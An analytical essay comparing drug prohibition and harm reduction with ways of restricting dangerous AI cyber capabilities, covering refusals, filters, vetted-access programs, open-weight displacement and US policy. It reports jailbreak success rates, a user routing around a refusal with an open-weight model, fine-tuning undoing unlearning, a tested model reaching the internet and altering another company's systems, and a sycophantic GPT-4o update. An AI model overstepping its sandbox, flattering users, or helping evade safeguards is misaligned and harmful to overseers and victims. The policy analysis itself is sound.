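# Harm Reduction and Prohibition as Models for Restricting Dangerous AI Capabilities

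## Prohibition, harm reduction and the ways AI capabilities are restricted

AI developers and governments restrict capabilities they consider dangerous, such as exploiting software flaws or giving technical help with biological weapons. Developers train models to decline some requests, keep some models from the public, and open others only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Drug policymakers have faced a similar choice for about a century, between banning a dangerous substance and making its use less harmful. Critics of AI restrictions draw on that history to argue that a ban sends users to a worse supply that nobody monitors.

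AI capabilities are difficult to restrict when defenders and attackers make the same requests. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches people's computers. A security worker at a hospital might ask an AI model what flaw the fix repairs and how an attacker could use it, so that she can decide whether to take machines offline until the update arrives. A criminal who wants to break into the hospital could send the same request. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

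A request like this is dual-use: it serves a legitimate user and an attacker equally well. The provider can answer both people, refuse both, or try to tell them apart. If it answers both, the criminal gets uplift, the ability a model gives a person beyond what they could do without it. If it refuses both, the hospital loses help too, and either person may switch to another model. This move from a restricted source to a substitute is called displacement. Telling the two apart takes information that the request does not contain, such as who is asking and what they have asked before. A capability's visibility is how much a provider or an authority can learn about who uses it and for what.

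### Legal regimes and a goal

Prohibition is an attempt to end an activity by banning its supply or use. For AI, the term covers refusals without exceptions, withheld models and legal bans.

Decriminalization drops the criminal penalties for using or possessing a drug but leaves its sale illegal. *Evaluating alternative cannabis regimes* argues that this halfway position is hard to justify and leaves buyers dependent on a black market. AI has no close equivalent. The nearest would be a law that let people run a dangerous model but banned publishing one.

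Regulated supply makes sale legal under conditions such as a licence, an age limit or a prescription. *Evaluating alternative cannabis regimes* predicts that marijuana use would rise more under legal sale than under decriminalization, because legal sellers would advertise and American regulators would struggle to stop them. Marlatt (1996), in *Harm Reduction*, traces supply by doctors to the Rolleston Committee, a group of British physicians who recommended in the 1920s that some addicts be prescribed narcotics so that they could lead useful lives.

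Harm reduction is a policy that tries to lower the damage an activity does without requiring that the activity stop. It is defined by its goal, so it can operate under any of these laws. Marlatt describes a program in Santa Cruz that gave drug users clean needles while California still banned needle exchange. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a 2001 chapter on tobacco, calls a policy harm reduction if its premise is that the unwanted behavior may continue and its aim is to lower the total damage, including the damage from continuing. A policy can meet both conditions without succeeding, and the chapter allows that a policy aimed purely at abstinence might reduce total harm more than any alternative.

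Marlatt, a psychologist at the University of Washington, set harm reduction against two older American views of drugs. On the moral model, drug use is a wrong that deserves punishment. On the disease model, addiction is an illness that needs treatment. The two conflict about the user but share an aim, which is to end use. Marlatt gave harm reduction four assumptions:

- It is a public health alternative to both models and judges behavior by its consequences.
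- It accepts abstinence as the ideal outcome and welcomes any step that lowers harm on the way.
- It grew mostly from the bottom up. Amsterdam's needle exchange began in 1984 after pressure from a union of drug users.
- It keeps the threshold for help low, so that nobody has to quit before getting service.

### Use, harm per use and total harm

Robert MacCoun, a scholar of law and public policy, gave the field its main analytical distinction. His *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998) separates three strategies: discouraging people from an activity, getting those who do it to do it less, and making each instance less damaging. They can work together, and they can also pull against each other. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, tie them together in a formula:

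**Total harm = number of users × uses per user × average harm per use**

The first two factors together give the amount of use, and total harm is that amount multiplied by the average harm per use. MacCoun and Martin calculate this for each type of harm and add up the results. They recommend judging every drug policy, including policing, on all three factors, because American policymakers had long considered almost only the number of users.

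The table applies the formula to invented figures.

| | Users | Uses per user per year | Harm per use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 50,000 |
| A safer product draws in more use | 1,500 | 12 | 3 | 54,000 |
| A ban halves use but worsens the supply | 500 | 10 | 12 | 60,000 |

In the second row, the safer product cuts harm per use by 40%, but use grows by 80%, so total harm rises by 8%. Total harm would have fallen only if use had grown by less than two thirds. In the third row, half as many people use the drug but total harm rises, which is the reformers' complaint about prohibition.

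Both directions occur in practice. According to the National Academies, low-tar and filter cigarettes led more people to smoke and led smokers to smoke more each day, which offsets at least part of any reduction in harm per cigarette. Drivers with air bags did drive less carefully, but road deaths still fell by between 13.8% and 26.1%, according to one study the chapter cites. The three factors are linked, but the formula cannot predict how much one will change when a policy changes another, so this has to be estimated from data.

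It also leaves out benefits. In *Philosophical Underpinnings*, a chapter of their book *Drug War Heresies*, MacCoun and Reuter (2001) count forgone benefits among the costs of prohibition, along with enforcement spending. These forgone benefits are large for AI. When a model refuses to help the hospital's security worker, a flaw may go unfixed, so a full count of harm has to include the damage that a refusal causes.

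### The AI levers, from mildest to most severe

The mildest restriction is refusal, in which the model or a filter attached to it declines a request. Developers usually train a model to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they rate well. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. The list of things to refuse overlaps heavily with the developer's acceptable use policy, the contract terms that bar users from certain purposes. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Only seven of the policies explicitly named weapons.

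Sophisticated attackers get past a model's trained refusals about half the time when they have ten tries, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Some developers therefore also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports good results for some biological knowledge but leaves open whether the method can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders use the same skills.

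Filters are separate programs that read the user's request or the model's answer and block what they classify as harmful. They catch some of what trained refusals miss, and a provider can back them up by capping a user's requests or banning the user.

Vetted access, which companies often call trusted access, gives fewer refusals or a stronger model to users who have proved their identity and purpose and who accept monitoring. It is stricter than a filter in one respect, because it denies the capability to everyone who has not passed the check, including people who would have used it well.

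In a staged release, the developer opens a model to a small group, watches what happens, and widens access later. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged release for developers who plan to publish a model's weights, because early users may reveal problems while the developer can still change its plans. Developers often combine staged release with vetting. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders under Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Anthropic published, that the defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

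Withholding goes further because the developer keeps the model to itself. Outsiders cannot misuse the model unless they steal it, but they also cannot use it for beneficial purposes such as defending a hospital.

Legal bans are the most severe option because they bind every developer in a country, including those that would rather not restrict anything. A ban can target uses or models. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to act against illegal use, with measures ranging from warnings to cutting off service, and guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must address. Klyman contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to disclose their use policies but not to enforce them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and declined it. The White House has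 a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly excludes open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

### Hosted and open-weight models

Most of these controls depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet. Every request passes through the provider, which can log it, refuse it or cut the user off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, and run or alter the model without the developer's involvement.

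Once a user runs a downloaded copy of a model, the developer cannot monitor its use. The user can switch off any filter that came with the model, and further training can remove the refusals trained into its weights. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed "unlearning", a technique meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a model. The developer also cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no way to recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

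Many people, however, use open-weight models through a company's servers, and that company could keep logs even though the developer cannot. A user who dislikes this can change hosts or buy hardware, but the hardware for large models is expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally cost at least $200,000, and those for DeepSeek v3 about $256,000. Renting costs much less upfront, and small models derived from large ones can run on a personal computer.

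Developers of open-weight models can still choose how strong to make their safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, which develops GLM, so the comparison deserves some caution. But CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had already found that GLM-5.2, the previous version, would help develop exploits despite its safeguards. The same openness can help defenders. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI.

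### How far behind open-weight models are

The capability lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best hosted models and in open-weight ones, is now measured in months. If it were years, displacement would matter little, because a refused user would find only a weak substitute.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag between open-weight and proprietary models by taking an open-weight model's score on a broad capability index and finding the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its own index in the first part of 2026.

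The estimated lag of open-weight models is somewhat longer for hacking ability. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in its earlier internal evaluations. CAISI, however, found a shorter lag on cyber tasks than overall. It matched GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model, to a closed model from February on cyber tasks and to one from December 2025 overall.

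These estimates depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Public scores may therefore overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That would make the true lag behind the frontier longer, but the private models would not help a user whom a public model has refused. For that user, a lag of three to seven months is a fair working range in late 2026.

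### The analogy, term by term

| Drug policy | AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| User | A person who wants a dangerous capability | Drug users want the drug itself; AI users want a result |
| Supply | Hosted models and published weights | Anyone can copy weights at almost no cost, so there is no shipment to seize |
| Substitute | An open-weight model, after a refusal or ban | It is usually weaker than the restricted model |
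| Overdose | A successful misuse, such as a break-in at a hospital | The victim is usually someone other than the user |
| Clinic | A vetted-access program | The entry requirements are strict |

The substitute row matters for the formula because displacement can change the harm per use. Under a drug ban, displacement tends to raise it, since users may die because they cannot know the purity of what they buy. A displaced AI user gets a model some months out of date, which may lower the harm per use, but also escapes monitoring, which may raise it. The net effect depends on the lag and on how much misuse the monitoring would have stopped.

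The clinic row departs from Marlatt's fourth assumption. A needle exchange takes people as they are, but a vetted-access program requires proof of identity and a legitimate purpose, so it resembles the high-threshold services Marlatt argued against. The program has to screen applicants because otherwise it would give criminals the same help as hospitals.

The main difference between drugs and AI capabilities is who gets hurt. MacCoun and Reuter judge that the vast majority of incidents of drug use harm nobody else, and that users themselves bear many of the harms that do occur. The difference is one of degree, since MacCoun and Martin report that none of nearly 50 categories of drug-related harm fell only on users, and some AI harms fall on the user, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update showed. But a criminal who breaks into a hospital with a model's help is not harmed when the attack succeeds.

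Much of the benefit of a harm reduction clinic comes from heroin users' own preference for clean needles and known doses. Attackers have no similar reason to use a monitored AI model and good reason to avoid one, so evidence that clinics help their patients does not carry over to attackers. Most of the benefit of vetted access must therefore come from helping defenders repair flaws sooner and keeping legitimate users on models that a provider can monitor.

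The gap also changes how a ban must be justified. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which MacCoun and Reuter take as the starting point for debates about drug law, permits coercion only to prevent harm to others. It takes some argument to show that drug prohibition meets that test, and many of its defenders add the paternalist case that users should be protected from themselves. A restriction on help with cyberattacks or weapons can be justified without paternalism. It still faces the two practical questions that MacCoun and Reuter ask about drug laws: whether the ban reduces harm to others after accounting for its side effects, and whether another measure would work as well with fewer drawbacks.

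## The case for outright restriction

Supporters of refusals and bans claim that a restriction stops enough people, for long enough, to justify what legitimate users lose. They rarely claim that it stops everyone. Their case has five premises: many would-be misusers give up at the first obstacle, the substitutes are worse, delay helps defenders, a refusal upholds a norm, and nobody can take back a released capability. Some of these can hold even if others fail.

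### Friction and weaker substitutes

Handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, but grocery stores do not stock them in the convenience aisle. *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?* (Miessler, 2026) uses this to argue for putting friction between a harmful impulse and the act. Miessler argues that a popular model should decline to help with self-harm, violence or hacking, and should ask the person what is going on. Miessler concedes that other models will help with these, but the argument requires only that most people do not have one of those in front of them at the wrong moment.

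Friction of this kind works on weak or short-lived intentions, so it works well against self-harm but badly against computer crime. The Firefox exploits cost about $1,000 each in computing, and few people spend that on an impulse. Lack of skill is a more plausible obstacle to computer crime. A person who cannot attack a network alone may also be unable to find an open-weight model, strip out its safeguards and connect it to hacking tools, so a refusal could stop even a determined person.

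People who do switch to open-weight models get a weaker model, and the gap could widen. AISI warns that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag does not predict whether they will match the more recent jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The law could also make open-weight substitutes harder to use. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea but wants to outlaw any model that fails a safety assessment. People mostly download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and a US ban can reach both. The banned model would then be available only on the kinds of sites that sell stolen credit cards, which ordinary companies and users do not visit.

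The usual objection to a ban is that only law-abiding people would obey it. MacCarthy replies that opponents of gun control say the same, and that gun bans have still improved public safety. The comparison holds only partly, because weights are far easier to copy than guns, and MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach offshore companies. But the largest open-weight models need rented servers or expensive hardware, so a ban that applied to cloud companies would restrict the strongest models most.

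### Time for defenders

A developer that holds a capability back gives defenders some months to repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Project Glasswing tried to use such a head start, and by the autumn of 2026 software makers were issuing patches at a record rate. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This pattern is what we would expect if the delay helped defenders, but it could also arise because attackers were slow to adopt AI.

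Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster than before. A head start in finding new flaws does little for an organization that has not fixed its old ones. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

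Defenders may also be poorly placed to use the delay. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that they cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Attackers can also learn from patches, as with Firefox. The delay is therefore valuable mainly to organizations that install fixes quickly, and a refusal that blocks defenders as well as attackers wastes part of it.

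### Norms and irreversibility

Two of the premises do not depend on how many people a refusal stops, and the first concerns norms. Miessler writes that models which help with murder or terrorism will exist but "shouldn't be the norm, for billions of people on Earth". MacCarthy makes a similar point about law, noting that governments forbid child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement even though determined offenders ignore the bans.

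The argument that refusals uphold norms has a practical version and a moral one. The practical version holds that what popular products will do affects what people regard as acceptable, an effect that researchers could in principle measure. The moral version holds that a company should not help with a murder even if the murderer will find help elsewhere, regardless of whether refusing reduces total harm. Neither version gives much reason to refuse dual-use requests. Hardly anyone thinks it wrong for a hospital's security worker to ask how a vulnerability works, so refusing her upholds no norm. The argument is also compatible with support for open models, and Miessler wants them to be at least as good as any closed one.

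The other premise is that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A developer who withholds weights can still publish them later, but cannot recall them once they are published. When nobody knows how much harm a capability will do, this favors withholding, because the developer can wait for better information. The argument has much less force for hosted models, which can be suspended and restored, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were in 2026. It also weakens when a rival is about to publish something equivalent, since withholding then preserves the choice only until the rival's release.

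### Anderljung and Hazell's framework

These premises explain why a restriction might work, but not when it is worth its cost. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, gave an early and still useful answer. They define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which leaves out accidents, and they divide the path to harm into steps that they call the Misuse Chain. Someone first acquires the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse. The misuse then causes harm by some route, and afterwards others respond. Society can intervene at three points:

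- **Capabilities.** A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, filter requests and answers, or check who its users are. Governments can restrict the computing power needed to build models. Either can also target what the attacker needs besides AI, such as the chemicals for a toxin or the convincing social media accounts for a propaganda campaign.
- **Harm.** Defenders can patch software, screen out fraudulent messages or slow the spread of fake images.
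- **Response.** Courts can punish offenders, and lawmakers can change the rules. US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for credit card fraud to $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later points. A filter sees only the request, whereas the police see what the person did with the answer. Nearly every restriction on capabilities therefore also hinders legitimate use. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as a product:

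**Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio**

The Value Ratio compares the harm from all misuses with the benefit from all legitimate uses:

**Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm per misuse ÷ average value per use)**

The Targetedness Ratio compares what the restriction does to each group:

**Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)**

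(The paper's verbal definition inverts the Targetedness Ratio, but its equation and later argument match the version here.) If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys, ignoring the cost of running it.

Displacement, in which blocked attackers switch to another model, can cancel the benefit of a very accurate filter. Suppose that a model does as much harm as good, so the Value Ratio is 1, and that a filter catches 80% of misuses and 5% of legitimate uses, a ratio of 16. If everyone it catches gives up, the product of the Value Ratio and the Targetedness Ratio is 16, and the filter prevents 16 times as much harm as the value it removes. Now suppose that blocked attackers switch to another model, so that a block prevents only 5% of the harm they would have done, while blocked legitimate users still lose 80% of the value. The second part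 of the Targetedness Ratio falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or one sixteenth, and the product falls to 1, so the filter removes as much value as the harm it prevents.

The paper names three conditions that favor restricting a capability:

1. Measures at the later points do not work well enough. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, because defense against them is so hard.
2. The harm from misuse is large, either compared with the benefit or in absolute terms. An app built to undress people in photographs fails the comparison. Drug discovery software may pass it and still deserve costly safeguards, since researchers made one such program propose more than 40,000 toxins in a few hours on a 2015 laptop.
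3. The restriction barely touches legitimate use.

Because of the third condition, Anderljung and Hazell prefer other measures to refusals, including invisible watermarks, logs that let police trace an answer to a user, and closer checks on accounts whose requests look suspicious over time. They doubt that a model could refuse the right requests for spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim), because a phishing email looks much like marketing. They suggest logging suspicious requests and think better screening of incoming mail may help more. Even for toxins, they propose an approval process for researchers who need the blocked answers.

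The framework dates from when OpenAI's image generator rejected a request for Joe Biden in a funny hat. It had no data for its ratios and left such estimates to future research. Later work has filled some of the gaps. Measurements of the capability lag indicate how much worse a blocked attacker's substitute is, which affects how much a block achieves. Developers have also put the idea of judging accounts into practice. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of legitimate requests that such safeguards block matters just as much to the formula.

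### Why developers block most cyber work

Cyber requests fail the third condition because so many are dual-use, but developers restrict them anyway. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) cites the dual-use problem as the reason the company's generally available models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work". These safeguards are meant to limit what malicious users can do while the company works to reduce false positives, the legitimate requests that its filters block by mistake. Security professionals can apply for an exemption.

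The restrictions cover only some security work. According to the help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), any user may still ask for secure code review, fixes to known problems, or a search for flaws in their own source code. The filters may interrupt malware analysis and tests of whether an exploit works, which is the kind of help the hospital's security worker wants.

Anthropic blocks so broadly because it has not found a more precise method that is also strong. In June 2026 it said it was holding back wider release of its Mythos-class models because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had robust enough safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests without the extra production safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but also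 refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic therefore relies on filters for much of the work of separating malicious requests from legitimate ones, and it chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" for them. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the company accepts poor targeting because it expects the harm from misuse to be large.

### The Zero Energy test

The best evidence for that expectation came in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The models had to find a route and take over the network without human help.

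Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. As recently as April, the best model had completed a much easier, small and weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

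The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore show what the safeguards hold back, which is relevant to an argument about removing them, rather than what a member of the public can do with these models. AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI uses that rating for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

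A second evaluator, Irregular, found more limited capabilities. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none in the top category. Both results support the case for restriction, because an attack that once required a skilled team now costs a few hundred dollars, at least against an unmonitored network. But a restriction may only delay access briefly. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on hacking, one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra will appear around the middle of 2027.

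### Legal instruments in the United States

Refusals bind only the company that chooses them. The US government's main tool for going further is Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies develop a classified test of cyber capability, and a model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer first releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that no outsider can catch errors and that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

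Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed the testing framework in August and that developers may decline to take part. MacCarthy considers the framework voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. The threat is credible because the government had already imposed such controls after someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

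The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, although the irreversibility argument applies most strongly to them. MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that, during a security test, got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would apparently exempt it from the review.

None of this gives the government a standing legal power to block a model on safety grounds. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would create one, but with a high threshold. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk. A "Critical" rating would probably not be enough, because it describes what a model can do, not what is about to happen. The threshold protects developers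 from arbitrary bans, but it fits poorly with the argument from irreversibility, which calls for acting before the weights are out, when a catastrophe may be possible but is not yet imminent.

### Does a refused user give up?

The friction argument works only if many refused users stop, and this premise has the least evidence behind it. The known cases suggest that they don't stop. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for simple security flaws in his own project. It found one that a single line of code could fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Anthropic's rules expressly allow people to test their own systems, so this was a false positive. Cornelißen notes that this is a single case, and it concerns a legitimate user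 with a task to finish.

Attackers have alternatives too. In the NCSC's account of the autumn attacks, hackers combined ready-made attack software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorized access to hosted models. The attack software does part of the setup that would have stopped a novice, which weakens the argument based on attackers' lack of skill. The use of resellers suggests that some criminals still find hosted models worth paying for, so the restrictions at least cost them money.

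But nobody can estimate from these cases how many people give up after a refusal, because investigators and journalists see only those who carried on. The NCSC's account also does not establish that the attackers had asked a hosted model first.

Providers, police and researchers could collect better evidence. A provider could count how many accounts rephrase a refused request and how many stop sending requests, although some of those users may have moved to another model. It could also tighten a filter on an announced date, and companies that host open-weight models could check whether security requests rose that week. Police could search seized computers for refusals that came before an attack. Researchers could ask novices to break into a simulated network after a hosted model has refused to help, and record how many manage to set up an open-weight model. Because these volunteers would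 have no criminal impulse that could pass, the trial would test whether lack of skill stops people, but not Miessler's argument about impulses.

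## The case for vetted, monitored access, and how the programs work

Refusing a dual-use request may stop some attackers, but it also stops the hospital's security worker. Supporters of vetted access argue that most of this loss is avoidable because the harm in such a request depends on who sends it and why. A provider that knows both and monitors what the person does could help the hospital and still refuse the criminal.

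Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a text-only filter blocks some legitimate users and lets through attackers who split a forbidden request into a series of ordinary questions. Asking users to explain why they are asking does not help much, because an attacker can type any explanation. An identity document, a university post or a government certificate is harder to fake.

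Under Wybitul's scheme, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and choose a check for each. While the model writes an answer, a classifier identifies whether it falls into one of these categories. If it does, and the user lacks the required credential, the system refuses and tells the user which check would unlock the answer. When the classification is uncertain, the system can log the exchange and review the answer before releasing it. For moderate risks, Wybitul proposes an identity check that costs less than $2 per user. Its main purpose is to leave a trail for investigators, which should deter some misuse. Higher risks would require a professional certificate.

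Wybitul argues that vetted access can only be an improvement for requests a model already refuses, since users can either accept the refusal or verify themselves. That is right if the checks keep attackers out and nothing else changes. But a developer that offers vetted access has less reason to worry about refusing everyone else, and may make its public model refuse more. For requests that models now answer freely, verification only adds a burden. Wybitul estimates that requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. The share for security work is probably higher, because so many people use models to write code.

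OpenAI adopted the same premise for its own program. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) states that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. Verification raises Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio because the restriction affects a smaller share of legitimate uses.

### From structured access to differential access

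The general idea predates the current programs. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information and a tool. A developer can share the file of parameters, or it can let people use the model without giving them the file. Structured access is the second approach. It requires controls on use, which determine who may use the system and for what, and controls on modification, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to get around the controls on use. Both kinds of control are easier to apply to a hosted model.

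Shevlane doubted that developers could get the same result by publishing a model with some information missing. Microsoft researchers had tried this by releasing DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text, without the code needed to generate replies. Users could generate no text without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of the model. Access through a server avoids this all-or-nothing outcome. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which only approved users could access.

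Credential checks for individual users came later. The survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still described proposals to verify that users were, for instance, certified security experts as hypothetical, and called for demonstrations.

Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, then turned the idea into a strategy for cyber defense called differential access. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage the distribution of riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Defenders would get priority in all three cases, even the last, so that they could prepare before adversaries have similar capabilities. The case for vetted access then depends less on keeping attackers out permanently, because a head start has some value even if it lasts only until attackers catch up.

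### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is the best documented example. It began with a single level of access, which Anthropic replaced with three tiers on October 6, 2026. Each tier relaxes the cyber safeguards on the Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models by a different amount.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
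| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids or flight software |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

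The hospital's security worker needs Defense Access. Her employer would apply, prove that it is a registered organization, describe its security work and confirm that it protects its accounts. Currently, it must require a second proof of identity at login (multi-factor authentication) and replace its API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the login method must also resist phishing, and the program will no longer allow long-lived keys. An independent researcher can apply with a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie.

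The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. These rules make sense because a criminal who cannot pass verification may try to steal a verified user's login or buy one from an illegal reseller.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they are authorized to test systems of this kind and explain what work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, since most operators do defensive work. The word "collaboration" does not specify who decides when the company and the government disagree.

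Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and anything the user describes as malicious. The program changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified security firm faces the same limits on biology as anyone else.

Members must accept monitoring. Anthropic keeps their data to look for misuse, and by default it requires that people can review what its automated systems flag. Organizations already exempt from data retention for the Fable or Mythos models may use the program without retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic also plans a system that would let eligible organizations hold the data in cloud storage they control. Only exempt organizations can use the program through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that does not yet support human review of the flags.

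Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time and at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants keep access to the public models and can reapply after seven days.

### How a small testing firm would get in

Hospitals might hire a three-year-old company with eight employees to break into their networks and report the weak points. The company would need Red Team Access because it writes exploits. That tier is available only through Claude Enterprise or Anthropic's developer console, so if the company were on a cheaper Team plan, it would first have to open another account. One of its administrators would then submit a single application with the company's legal name, address and registration number.

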